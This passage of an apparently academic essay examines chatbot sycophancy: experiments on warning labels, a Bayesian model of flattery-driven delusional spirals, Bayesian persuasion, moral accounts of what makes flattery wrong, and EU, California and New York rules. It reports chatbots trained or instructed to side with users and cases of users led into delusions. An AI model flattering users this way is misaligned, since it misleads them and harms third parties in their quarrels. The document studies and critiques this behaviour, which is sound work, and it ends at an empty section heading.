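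If this is right, a more personal warning should work better. The political experiments do not settle whether it does. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked as well as the one describing the particular conversation, but their participants could supply the missing detail themselves. Anyone who supports new housing can tell which way a chatbot is leaning when it lists the drawbacks, but a general warning about flattery leaves the user to work out which compliments are unearned. Inattention may also be only part of the problem. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue from a mathematical model that flattery can mislead even a perfect reasoner.

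An experiment could separate these explanations by having one chatbot agree with people and another oppose them on the same questions, with and without the same disclosure. If disclosure worked only against the opposing chatbot, the flattery labels likely failed because the chatbot was agreeing with people. If it worked equally well against both, the labels failed because of what they left out.

### What the disclosures told people

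The flattery labels disclosed that the chatbot might agree with the user, but not that anyone had arranged this or why. The chatbot in the experiment had explicit instructions to regard the user as in the right, so "may agree" was an understatement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave their participants the equivalent instructions almost in full. The closest match for flattery would be a card that read "this chatbot has been told to take your side, whatever you did", which would leave the woman much less room to think she was the exception.

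The political disclosures also mentioned motives, which the flattery labels did not. None of these experiments tested incentive disclosure, and it is hard to predict how well it would work. A campaign's wish to win votes is easy to grasp and resent, while a company's wish to please its customers can look like good service. If a chatbot learned to flatter in training, there is also no instruction to show the user. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that their card combined the aim, the method and the order to conceal it, so nobody knows which part caused the effect.

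These differences matter for the claim that disclosure cures the wrong but not the harm, because disclosure may cure the wrong only if it is fairly complete. Susser and colleagues ask for the "who", "how" and "why", but the warning labels gave only part of the "how" and none of the "why". By this standard, the labels probably disclosed too little to remove the wrong in the experiment where influence most clearly survived. The card with the chatbot's instructions came much closer to the standard, and it also removed about half of the influence.

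In these experiments, the disclosure that did more to address the wrong also did more to reduce the harm, so they do not show disclosure curing one and leaving the other untouched. But the two did not disappear together either, because 6.3 points of persuasion remained even when people had read the chatbot's orders. The fourth premise of the covert-influence account therefore seems safest in a weaker form, that knowing about an influence reduces its effect, sometimes by a lot, without removing it. Some of the remaining persuasion may have been legitimate, because the chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and people can still learn from someone they know is an advocate. The woman has less to learn from an answer that would have been the same whatever she had done.

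### What a warned user can do about it

A user who takes a warning seriously can discount what the chatbot told her, but the warning doesn't show her what the chatbot left out. In the warning-label experiment, the chatbot had instructions not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it. Someone who trusted its verdict less might therefore still have finished the conversation without any mention of an apology. This could help explain why the warnings did so little for people's willingness to make amends. Labels are also a poor remedy for flattery that works by omission.

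Training people to ask better questions is meant to fix this by changing what the chatbot tells them. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items in survival problems. Participants made their own ranking, discussed it with an AI assistant, then settled on a final one. They did this before and after a lesson on writing prompts, which for some dealt specifically with sycophancy. The more mistakes people brought to the conversation, the worse the AI's advice and their final rankings were. The training made the AI less likely to repeat their wrong rankings directly, so its advice improved, but their errors still ended up in its answers.

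*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes Reddit users who devised their own methods. They tested ChatGPT with business ideas they knew were bad, compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or pretended to be someone else. Unlike a warning label, these methods produce evidence about a particular answer, but they take effort and some willingness to hear bad news. They would not have helped in the warning-label experiment, where the chatbot was instructed to side with the user.

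A warning could still reduce harm by keeping people away from the chatbot. Participants who saw the flattery warnings were less inclined to use it again, and in ordinary life some would presumably close the window before the eighth turn. An experiment that asks everyone to finish the same conversation can't measure this benefit. It also can't measure the harm that keeping people away might do, which is possible because Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot can be better than none. A warning would probably help the woman if it led her to ask a friend about her brother, but it might not if it stopped her from checking a tax bill. Any effect could also fade as the banner became familiar, a risk that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise about their own disclosure.

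### Correcting a belief afterwards

A company may discover only later that its chatbot has been flattering people, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It can then tell them, but they may keep believing what the flattery led them to believe. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them false reports of how well they had done. The experimenters then explained that they had decided the scores in advance and at random. People told they had done well still had a higher opinion of their ability at the task than people told they had done badly.

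One likely reason is that people look for explanations of what they have been told, and keep those explanations after the evidence is discredited. Someone with a high score might recall that she has always been sensitive to other people's moods. That memory still seems to support her belief in her ability after she learns that the score was invented. Similarly, once the chatbot has told the woman that her brother was at fault, she may remember two earlier dinners that he spoiled. An announcement that the chatbot was too agreeable that week would not make her forget them. A warning at the start of a conversation should work better, because she has not yet begun to recall such memories, but she would need to keep the warning in mind as she recalled them.

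Some participants in the 1975 study received a fuller explanation. The experimenters told them that the scores were false and described how first impressions can survive even after people learn that the evidence was worthless. This generally did away with the mistaken self-assessments. A label about flattery's effect on people's own judgement might likewise do more than one about the chatbot's habits. The longer banner in the warning-label experiment came closer to this by mentioning harm to relationships, and it did no better than the plain one. But it did not explain how agreement makes people surer of themselves.

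Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues told all their participants afterwards that the chatbot's stance was part of the experiment and not a real judgement. They measured how right people felt only before this debriefing, so their results don't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Asking the same questions again a week later would be worthwhile, if only because experimenters who flatter people about real quarrels have their own duty to undo the effect.

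More recent evidence suggests that a correction can work when it addresses the content of the belief. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Some of the chatbots were instructed to promote the theory and made people believe it more, but later corrections reversed the effect. However, people can check a conspiracy theory's claims against a public record. To correct the woman's belief in the same way, a company would first have to know that its chatbot had given her the wrong answer, then go back to her conversation and bring up the debt, the holiday and the promise to repay by the spring.

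## Why a user who knows the strategy can still be misled

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, flattery sometimes misleads even an ideal reasoner who knows how the chatbot works. This simulated user forgets nothing and revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. So when warned users stay as sure of themselves as unwarned ones, the reason need not be carelessness, such as forgetting the banner or assuming it was meant for other people. Chandra and colleagues also mention two real people, Eugene Torres, who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions continued.

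### The model

The user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous. The vaccine is safe, but she starts out giving that a 50% chance. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, which could be that day's headlines. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
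3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it flatters, choosing the report that best supports the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule:

new odds of danger = old odds × (probability of the report if the vaccine is dangerous ÷ probability of the report if it is safe).

One version of the chatbot may make up a fact when it flatters her, while another can only choose between the two true facts. Both versions support whatever she said last, and neither is aimed at convincing her that the vaccine is dangerous.

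A naive user assumes that π is zero. She makes the same mistake as the user in Batista and Griffiths's model, who treats examples chosen to fit her guess as unbiased evidence. An informed user knows all four steps, but not the value of π or which replies are flattery. She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and revises that belief too as the conversation goes on. She is like someone who has read, understood and believed an unusually thorough warning.

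This model fits the woman's quarrel only if the facts are new to her, such as how other families deal with unpaid loans. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from a chatbot that merely repeated her own complaints about her brother.

### One round by hand

Suppose the user is undecided but says she thinks the vaccine is dangerous, and the chatbot replies that a child had a severe allergic reaction. If she is naive, she reasons that an impartial chatbot would report this kind of fact with probability 0.6 if the vaccine were dangerous and 0.4 if it were safe, so her belief that it is dangerous rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

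Now suppose she knows that π is 0.5 and that the chatbot may fabricate. A flattering reply supports her whatever the truth is, so the probability of a supporting report is

- if dangerous: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80
- if safe: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70

Her belief rises to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.70), or about 0.53.

If the chatbot can only select, a flattering reply supports her unless both facts point the other way. That happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the vaccine is dangerous and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if it is safe. The probability of a supporting report is then

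- if dangerous: 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.72
- if safe: 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52

and her belief rises to about 0.58. The same method gives the effect of a report that contradicts her.

| User | Belief in danger after a supporting report | After a contradicting report |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 60% | 40% |
| Knows π is 0.5, chatbot may fabricate | 53% | 40% |
| Knows π is 0.5, chatbot only selects | 58% | 37% |

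The informed user at 53% has reasoned correctly. The report is a little more likely if the vaccine is dangerous, so she should move slightly in that direction, even though it takes her further from the truth. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that a person who uses the correct probabilities never moves away from the truth on average, though she may in a particular case. Here, since the vaccine is safe, seven in ten such users hear a supporting report and rise to 53%, while three in ten hear a contradicting one and fall to 40%. Their average belief in danger drops to 49.3%. Naive users talking to the same chatbot would rise to 54% on average. Knowing the strategy therefore moves users slightly towards the truth on average instead of away from it, but most informed users still end the round more mistaken than they began.

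### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π. They counted how many users ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, an event they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

Naive users rarely reached this point with an impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that fabricated support in every round, half of them did, because such a chatbot gives no information about the vaccine and users become certain of whichever opinion they happened to voice early on. Even at a π of 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled naive users less often than the flattering one at every π above zero, so false information explains only part of the effect. Flattery also compounds errors,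 because a user who leans the wrong way is more likely to voice that view and hear it confirmed. When the flattering chatbot could only select true facts, naive users went wrong less often than when it could fabricate them, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot.

Informed users did much better. The vertical axis of the published charts runs to 0.6 for naive users but only to 0.015 for informed ones, as the marketing news site PPC Land points out, so at most about 1.5% of informed users went wrong at any value of π. They still went wrong significantly more often with the fabricating chatbot than with an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but the rate fell from 0.6 upwards. With the selecting chatbot, the rate kept rising with π. It was significantly above the impartial chatbot's rate from 0.2 upwards, and it overtook the fabricating chatbot's rate.

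Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50 to 70% for real models. Anthropic's figure for conversations about relationships is lower, at 25%, but it is also in the range where the informed user remains vulnerable.

### Why selected truths are harder to discount

An informed user can estimate π from how often the chatbot supports her. Suppose she keeps saying that the vaccine is dangerous. An impartial chatbot would support her in 60% of rounds if she were right, but one that fabricates every time supports her in all of them even if she is wrong. She soon stops believing it because an impartial chatbot would not agree that often. This explains why the rate of spirals falls when a fabricating chatbot flatters most of the time.

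If she is wrong and the chatbot always flatters her by selecting facts, it supports her in only 64% of rounds, because in the rest both facts contradict her. If she is right and the chatbot is honest, it supports her in 60%. She can't easily tell these two situations apart over a hundred rounds. Chandra and colleagues also suspect that flattery is harder to detect when a chatbot selects facts than when it invents them.

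She could test for flattery by voicing the opposite opinion. An impartial chatbot would support that opinion in 40% of rounds if she had been right all along, while the selecting flatterer would support it in 84% if she had been wrong. But the user in the model voices each opinion in proportion to how strongly she believes it, so the surer she becomes, the less often she voices the opposite opinion and could expose the flattery. Similarly, the woman is least likely to test the chatbot by telling her brother's side of the story when she feels sure he was at fault.

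Selected facts also deserve more weight than possible fabrications. A chatbot that can invent support can always offer some. One that can only select facts needs at least one that supports the user's view, and it is more likely to have one if she is right. A user who knows the strategy should therefore discount the facts only slightly, so her belief stays at 58%, close to the naive user's 60%.

The selecting chatbot is therefore both more informative and riskier. After one round at a π of 0.5, it lowers the average informed user's belief in danger to 47.9%, compared with 49.3% for the fabricating chatbot and 48% for one she knows to be impartial. Its reports move her further in both directions, so she learns more on average but is also more likely to have an unlucky run that leaves her confident and wrong.

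At high values of π, counting only spirals also makes the fabricating chatbot look less harmful than it is. A user who has learned to ignore it stays near 50%. She is not deluded, and compared with having no chatbot she has lost only time, but an impartial chatbot would probably have taught her that the vaccine was safe.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists already knew that a person can influence a rational audience even when the audience understands that person's strategy. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must report the result honestly.

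Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that implicates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. A defendant it implicates is then as likely to be guilty as innocent. The model assumes that the judge convicts in a tie, so she convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, although she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

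The judge's beliefs are right on average. She thinks each of 60 defendants is 50% likely to be guilty and the other 40 are certainly innocent, which averages out to the true rate of 30%. The prosecutor gains because she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. He raises her suspicion just enough for her to convict the 60, and making her certain that the other 40 are innocent loses him no convictions, because she would have acquitted them anyway.

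The judge is also right about 70 defendants in 100, just as she would be if she acquitted everyone, but different people suffer from her errors. Acquitting everyone would free 30 guilty people, whereas she now convicts 30 innocent ones. Flattery that a user knows about could similarly do her little harm on average while shifting her errors onto people like the woman's brother, who never agreed to it.

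The parallel is imperfect because the prosecutor wants a particular verdict, whereas the chatbot in the model supports whatever the user said last. The judge also knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, while the user has to estimate π. Finally, the prosecutor must report whatever he finds, though *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) identifies conditions under which someone who can withhold results persuades just as well.

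The case of the informed user helps a defender of the split claim answer the objection that flattery must have bypassed a user's judgement if it still misleads her after a warning. In the model, this user weighs every report correctly and is still occasionally misled, which makes her more like the drinker who knowingly bought the wine. This defence does not work on the faulty-state account.

### A limit on how often informed users go wrong

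Chandra and colleagues do not give an upper limit on how often informed users go wrong, but one follows from their assumptions. The user starts with even odds, so her odds that the vaccine is dangerous start at 1. If it is in fact safe, then before every round the average of her possible new odds equals her current odds. In the worked example with the fabricating chatbot, a supporting report multiplies her odds by 0.80/0.70 and arrives with probability 0.7. A contradicting report multiplies them by 0.20/0.30 and arrives with probability 0.3. The average multiplier is

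0.7 × (0.80/0.70) + 0.3 × (0.20/0.30) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

Her odds therefore behave like the money of a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and never goes into debt. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) uses this comparison and states Jean Ville's 1939 result that the chance such a gambler ever holds £c is at most 1/c. If the chance were higher, he could stop as soon as he reached £c and leave with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Being 99% sure of the falsehood means odds of 99 to 1, so the chance that an informed user ever becomes that sure is at most 1/99, or about 1%, however long the conversation lasts.

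Most of that 1% could occur without any flattery. A user who rightly trusts an impartial chatbot becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by twelve. The chance of this within 100 rounds is about 0.7%. The informed user is on average at most about 0.3 percentage points more likely than she is to become that sure of the falsehood.

The 1/99 limit applies to the rate averaged over the values of π that the user initially thought possible, so the rate can exceed 1/99 for some chatbots if it is lower for others. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) makes the same point about a similar limit in statistical testing.

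The limit is higher for someone who already leans towards the falsehood. *Derivation of Kerridge’s law* (Fowlie, 2021) proves a version in which the limit is multiplied by the starting odds. If the woman begins 80% sure that her brother was at fault, her odds are 4 to 1 and the limit rises to 4/99, or about 4%. People also act on much less than 99% confidence. If 90% were enough to stop her from apologising, the limit would be 1/9 if she started at even odds and 4/9 if she started at 4 to 1. These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower.

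The limit also assumes that the user thinks frequent flattery is possible. Suppose she reads a notice that the chatbot occasionally flatters, and becomes certain that π is 0.1, when the chatbot fabricates support in every round. She will be 99% sure of the falsehood once reports in its favour outnumber the others by fourteen, compared with twelve for a naive user. About half of such users would end up certain of the wrong answer, much as they would have without the notice.

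## Which protections each view of the wrong requires

A company whose notice understates how often its chatbot flatters could correct the notice or change the chatbot. Which of these it owes its users depends on what makes flattery wrong.

The table lists the protections each view requires and how an outsider could check whether a company has provided them. The last row covers the view that only setbacks to people's interests matter, not wrongs.

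| View | Protection it requires | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | A disclosure that users notice and understand, ideally about the reply in front of them | Ask users who was influencing them, how and why |
| Assent | An unflattering default, a real option to refuse flattery, and consent that lapses unless the user renews it | See whether people can refuse easily and still use the chatbot |
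| Faulty state | Replies that do not lead to mistaken beliefs, unfitting emotions or poor choices | Measure what people believe and do afterwards |
| Indifference | Training that rewards replies for showing people good reasons | Examine what the company rewarded, and why |
| Harm only | Limits on design, monitoring, and care for third parties, whatever the user has accepted | Measure the effects on users and on the people they deal with |

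### What the protections involve

Users who rely on a disclosure are trusting the company's word. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company can misreport its purpose, and they argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Their model is the European Union's regulation on political advertising, which requires an advertisement to name its sponsor and, if the advertiser used personal data to target people, to explain how the advertiser selected them. A similar rule could cover a chatbot company's training incentives. Another reason to make disclosure compulsory is that a company that disclosed voluntarily might look worse than rivals that kept quiet. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign behind it.

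Tools that flag flattery are still too unreliable to judge individual replies. Until they improve, a company could show the woman the verdict its AI would have given her brother, which requires no detector.

The assent account requires that refusing flattery be about as easy as accepting it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes about "sludge", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as deliberately making an action harder than necessary so that people won't choose it. A company would be using sludge if it put its candid setting four menus deep or asked users every morning whether they were sure they wanted honesty. European data-protection law already has a suitable rule, which is that people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

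Any chatbot will influence its users somehow, but the company is still answerable for the influence it chooses. The company might object that every chatbot must have some manner, so a flattering default is no worse than any alternative. Some defenders of nudges argue similarly that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers them with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a packed underground train. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

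The faulty-state account requires tests of what people believe and do after a conversation. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update measured only whether users liked the replies. The tests also have to count both undeserved reassurance and undeserved blame. Suppose 100 people describe quarrels and 60 of them were at fault. A chatbot that clears everyone misleads 60 people, and one that blames everyone misleads 40. A test that counted only undeserved reassurance would give the chatbot that blames everyone a perfect score.

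Some styles of reply may do better on such tests. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could include several points of view, or ask questions to help people think before it validates them. If the chatbot had asked the woman what she and her brother had agreed about the money, she would have had to mention the broken promise herself.

The indifference account requires the company to change what it rewards, not just to reward agreement less. In the earlier example, raters' preferences gave agreeing replies a score 1 point higher, and hard training raised the rate of agreement from 50% to 95%. If the developer subtracted 1 point from every agreeing reply, agreement would stay at 50% whether or not the user was right, so the chatbot's verdicts would be correct only half the time. If the developer instead gave the extra point to the correct verdict, the same training would produce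 that verdict 95% of the time. Someone would have to work out which verdict was correct, perhaps raters who had read both sides of the quarrel. This would be expensive, and paying for it would be good evidence that the company cared about users' reasons.

A view concerned only with harm is stricter than the others in some respects and laxer in others. It protects the woman's brother, whom her consent cannot bind. It may also require a company to watch for conversations that are going badly, even if that means scanning what people wrote in private. But it allows a company to flatter people secretly if nobody ends up worse off, and it allows the lie that kept Sally from smoking.

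### The protections applied to the quarrel

Suppose the chatbot is about to tell the woman that she was right to walk out and owes nobody an apology. On the covert-influence account, the company may let the chatbot give this answer if it makes clear to her that it trained the chatbot on users' approval and that the chatbot would have sided with her brother if he had asked. On the assent account, she should get the answer only if she recently chose a setting that she knew would make the chatbot take her side, and could just as easily have left it off.

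On the faulty-state account, the chatbot has to change its answer unless the woman would see through the flattery. The chatbot could tell her, as gently as she likes, that her brother chose a bad moment but had a point about the money. The indifference account would probably lead to much the same answer, but the company's reasons for giving it would also matter. If the company had merely found that mild criticism kept people subscribed for longer, the woman could still complain about how it chose the answer, even though the answer was fair.

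Someone concerned only with harm would ask what she is likely to do next. If she will calm down and ring her brother anyway, a comforting answer tonight does little harm. If she is deciding whether to keep his two thousand pounds, the chatbot should mention the debt, whatever setting she has chosen.

The views differ most when a user asks for flattery and fully understands what she is getting. She then has no complaint on the covert-influence and assent accounts. She may have none on the indifference account either, if the company supplies the praise because she has good reason to want comfort and does not present it as a verdict. On the faulty-state account, it still matters whether she ends up believing the praise.

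### Protections that several views share

Much of the disagreement disappears if a chatbot assesses users' conduct on its merits whenever they ask, unless they have knowingly chosen something else. The assent account requires this default. The default also leaves less hidden influence to disclose, fewer mistaken beliefs to correct and less harm to the people users quarrel with. If the company achieves it by rewarding attention to the merits, it also satisfies the indifference account. A company can therefore adopt this default without first deciding what makes flattery wrong.

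Every view of the wrong also supports testing for flattery before release and publishing the results. Users need the results to understand how a chatbot influences them and what a setting would change. Without the tests, a company cannot know whether it is misleading or harming people, and would have trouble showing that it cares about their reasons. The tests need to cover personal advice as well as factual questions, because a chatbot that does well on one may do badly on the other.

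There is also broad support for a chatbot answering truthfully when a user sincerely asks whether it is flattering her. A true answer ends the concealment, gives her a chance to refuse the flattery and may correct her belief. Someone concerned only with harm would usually want this too, though perhaps not if the truth would crush an already desperate user.

No developer has yet trained flattery away completely, and the views differ about which protections the remaining flattery requires. The main reason for limits that apply even when a user objects is concern about harm, and these limits are the most likely to seem paternalistic.

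### Whether refusing to flatter adults is paternalist

An adult who wants to be flattered may resent being refused. She knows what she is asking for, and she bears most of the consequences. A company or government that refuses her for her own good seems to treat her as a child.

This objection rests on the classic principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good "is not a sufficient warrant". The principle still allows several of the protections. Mill thinks the law may require a warning label on poison, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are dangerous. A notice about flattery also leaves people free to be flattered, though Mill's reason fits it less well, because some people might prefer to enjoy praise without hearing what it is worth. An unflattering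 default that the user can change leaves the choice to her as well. The objection therefore applies mainly to protections that she cannot turn off.

One reply is that the request may not be a free and informed choice. Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. Feinberg develops this idea into soft paternalism, which protects people only from choices that are not voluntary enough to count as their own. The woman has just walked out of a family dinner, so she may be in no state to decide how honest her adviser should be.

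This argument better justifies delaying flattery than refusing it. The chatbot could ask whether she wants comfort or an opinion, and the company could let her switch to a flattering setting the next morning but not at midnight. If she still wanted it after sleeping and reading some sample replies, the argument would no longer apply to her. The company also can't treat her wish for flattery as proof that her judgement is impaired, because then nobody could validly choose it.

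Another reply appeals to harm to others. In Mill's own example, if a man's extravagance leaves him unable to pay his creditors, society may punish him for failing them, but not for the extravagance. Similarly, to protect the woman's brother, a company can refuse to tell her that she may keep his money, without taking any view about what is good for her.

Much flattery, however, harms no third party. A man who wants to hear that his watercolours belong in a gallery is not cheating anyone. Even in quarrels, the harm can be too indirect to justify a ban. A friend who takes someone's side in a quarrel may also make them slower to apologise, and nobody would prohibit that. Concern for third parties is therefore a better reason to limit particular endorsements, such as encouraging someone to ignore a debt or keep watch on a former partner, than to ban all flattery.

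A company may also decline to flatter people without restricting them. A bookshop that stocks no horoscopes leaves its customers free to buy them elsewhere. Mill's principle limits the use of power against people's will, and declining to sell something is not normally a use of power. This holds even when a calm, well-informed adult wants flattery that would hurt nobody.

Refusing to flatter users can still be paternalist, because Shiffrin's account of paternalism covers omissions as well as actions. It includes withholding help because one trusts one's own judgement about another person's affairs over hers. A company that refused to flatter users because it thought they could not handle flattery would be paternalist in this sense. But the company could have a reason of its own that doesn't depend on what users can handle. Similarly, a translator may refuse to mistranslate a letter, even if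 the client would find the false version more cheering, because the translator is unwilling to pass off an invention as a translation.

The reply is also weaker when users have fewer alternatives. If the law banned every company from offering a flattering chatbot, an adult who wanted one could not go elsewhere, and the government would have to justify the ban on other grounds. A ban is much easier to justify for children.

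### How the law mixes the views

The European Union's AI Act combines a disclosure rule with a ban on certain kinds of manipulation. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The rule reflects the covert-influence account only minimally, since someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about a quarrel already knows it is a machine.

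Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans providers outright from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive AI techniques under certain conditions. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour significantly, or actually do so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or to others. The article therefore combines hidden influence, faulty decisions and harm.

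The ban applies only when all of these conditions hold, so it is narrower than any one view would make it. Suppose the woman lived in Dublin and the chatbot took her side. Nobody designed it to manipulate her, so a court might well find that it used no purposefully manipulative technique. A missed apology and a late repayment would probably not count as significant harm either.

Disclosure does not automatically exempt a company from the ban. According to recital 29, an introductory passage of the Act, the techniques in question include ones that people are aware of but still cannot control or resist, and the provider need not have intended the harm. The drafters evidently did not think that knowing about an influence always protects people.

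California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is AI. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and people injured by a violation can sue. None of these duties specifically concerns flattery. A similar AI notice made no detectable difference in the warning-label experiment, although its participants would not have mistaken the chatbot for a person.

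The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (S9051B, 2026) goes much further. It bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" with minors, one of twelve kinds of feature it classes as unsafe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Despite its title, it covers most chatbots that hold an open-ended conversation, with exceptions such as customer service tools that cannot discuss anything else. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

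Disclosure and consent cannot make these features lawful for a child. The attorney general does not have to show that the flattery misled or hurt anyone, and contract terms waiving a company's liability are void. A fifteen-year-old in Buffalo cannot get a flattering chatbot by choosing a setting, and her parents cannot sign away the company's liability for providing one.

The law also affects adults. A company may provide the listed features only to users it has checked are adults, and it can't just take their word for it. An adult who would rather not prove her age therefore gets a chatbot without those features. Although the law is meant to protect children, it gives her something close to the unflattering default that the assent account requires. Adults who pass the check can still get the flattery.

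However, the law is loosely drafted. It does not define flattery or sycophancy, and the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed disagreed about whether a warm tone counts. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the policy analyst Justine Gluck thinks such wording leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. If a chatbot calls one line of a twelve-year-old's poem lovely, the company may not know whether it has broken the law. Another clause bans replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, so "I think your brother had a point" might also violate the law, though it is the opposite of flattery.

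Some of the other clauses may reduce flattery indirectly. A chatbot is not allowed to use what a child told it about her health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. That should limit how much more agreeable some models become as they learn about a user, but it would also prevent them from using the fact that she had already promised to apologise.

Gluck sees the law as part of a shift from basic disclosure towards regulating how companies design and run their chatbots. California has moved in the same direction. Levy reports that in September 2026 it adopted a law requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit. These requirements fit a view concerned with harm, and the audit resembles the outside check that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want for disclosures.

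None of these laws gives adults a general claim not to be manipulated. Sunstein proposed such a right in 2025 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, worked out how it would apply to artificial intelligence, among other things. In an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft*, he argues that Kantians and people who care about welfare can both accept a moral right against manipulation. Kantians object that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy, while those who care about welfare object that it replaces a person's choices with those of an outsider, who usually knows less about that person's situation.

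Sunstein is more cautious about making this a legal right, because a general law against manipulation could be vague and too broad, and recommends starting with bans on particular practices. New York has done roughly this for children, though its experience may show that "flattery" is too imprecise to ban. It might be better to ban companies from presenting a reply as an impartial assessment after their own tests have shown that the model usually sides with whoever is asking. The woman could complain about that practice even if she rang her brother the next day and lost nothing.

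### Warnings and safer designs

American product liability law deals with a similar question about physical products. Suppose a company sells a garden shredder with no guard over the blades, only an accurate, easy-to-read sticker telling people to keep their hands away. People will still lose fingers, and a guard would cost a few dollars. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law published by the American Law Institute in 1998, holds that a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a risk by changing the design generally has to do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

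The *Restatement* gives practical reasons for this rule. Warnings may not reach everyone, and people who see them may be inattentive or too unmotivated to follow them. The experiments on flattery labels suggest a further reason, that people can read a warning and still fail to correct for what it describes.

Under the rule, a manufacturer that cannot reasonably make a product safer, such as a kitchen knife, may still sell it with a good warning. A warning is therefore not enough for a chatbot if a less flattering version was feasible and would have kept most of the product's usefulness. Some evidence suggests that such versions are often feasible. OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update within days, and Anthropic's next model flattered people about relationships half as often as its predecessor. A company could reply that reducing flattery might also make a chatbot colder or more likely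 to contradict people who are right, which would count against the less flattering design.

California, where most of the private suits against OpenAI are, has its own two tests for defective design. A product can fail because it is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or because the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The second test depends partly on whether a safer design was feasible. A prominent warning could help a company on the first test, since people who know that a chatbot flatters should expect less of it. It would help less on the second if it left users nearly as misled as before.

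These rules would not help the woman, because product liability mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property, and a lost apology is neither. The cases that have reached the courts involve deaths, delusions and violence.

### The suits against OpenAI

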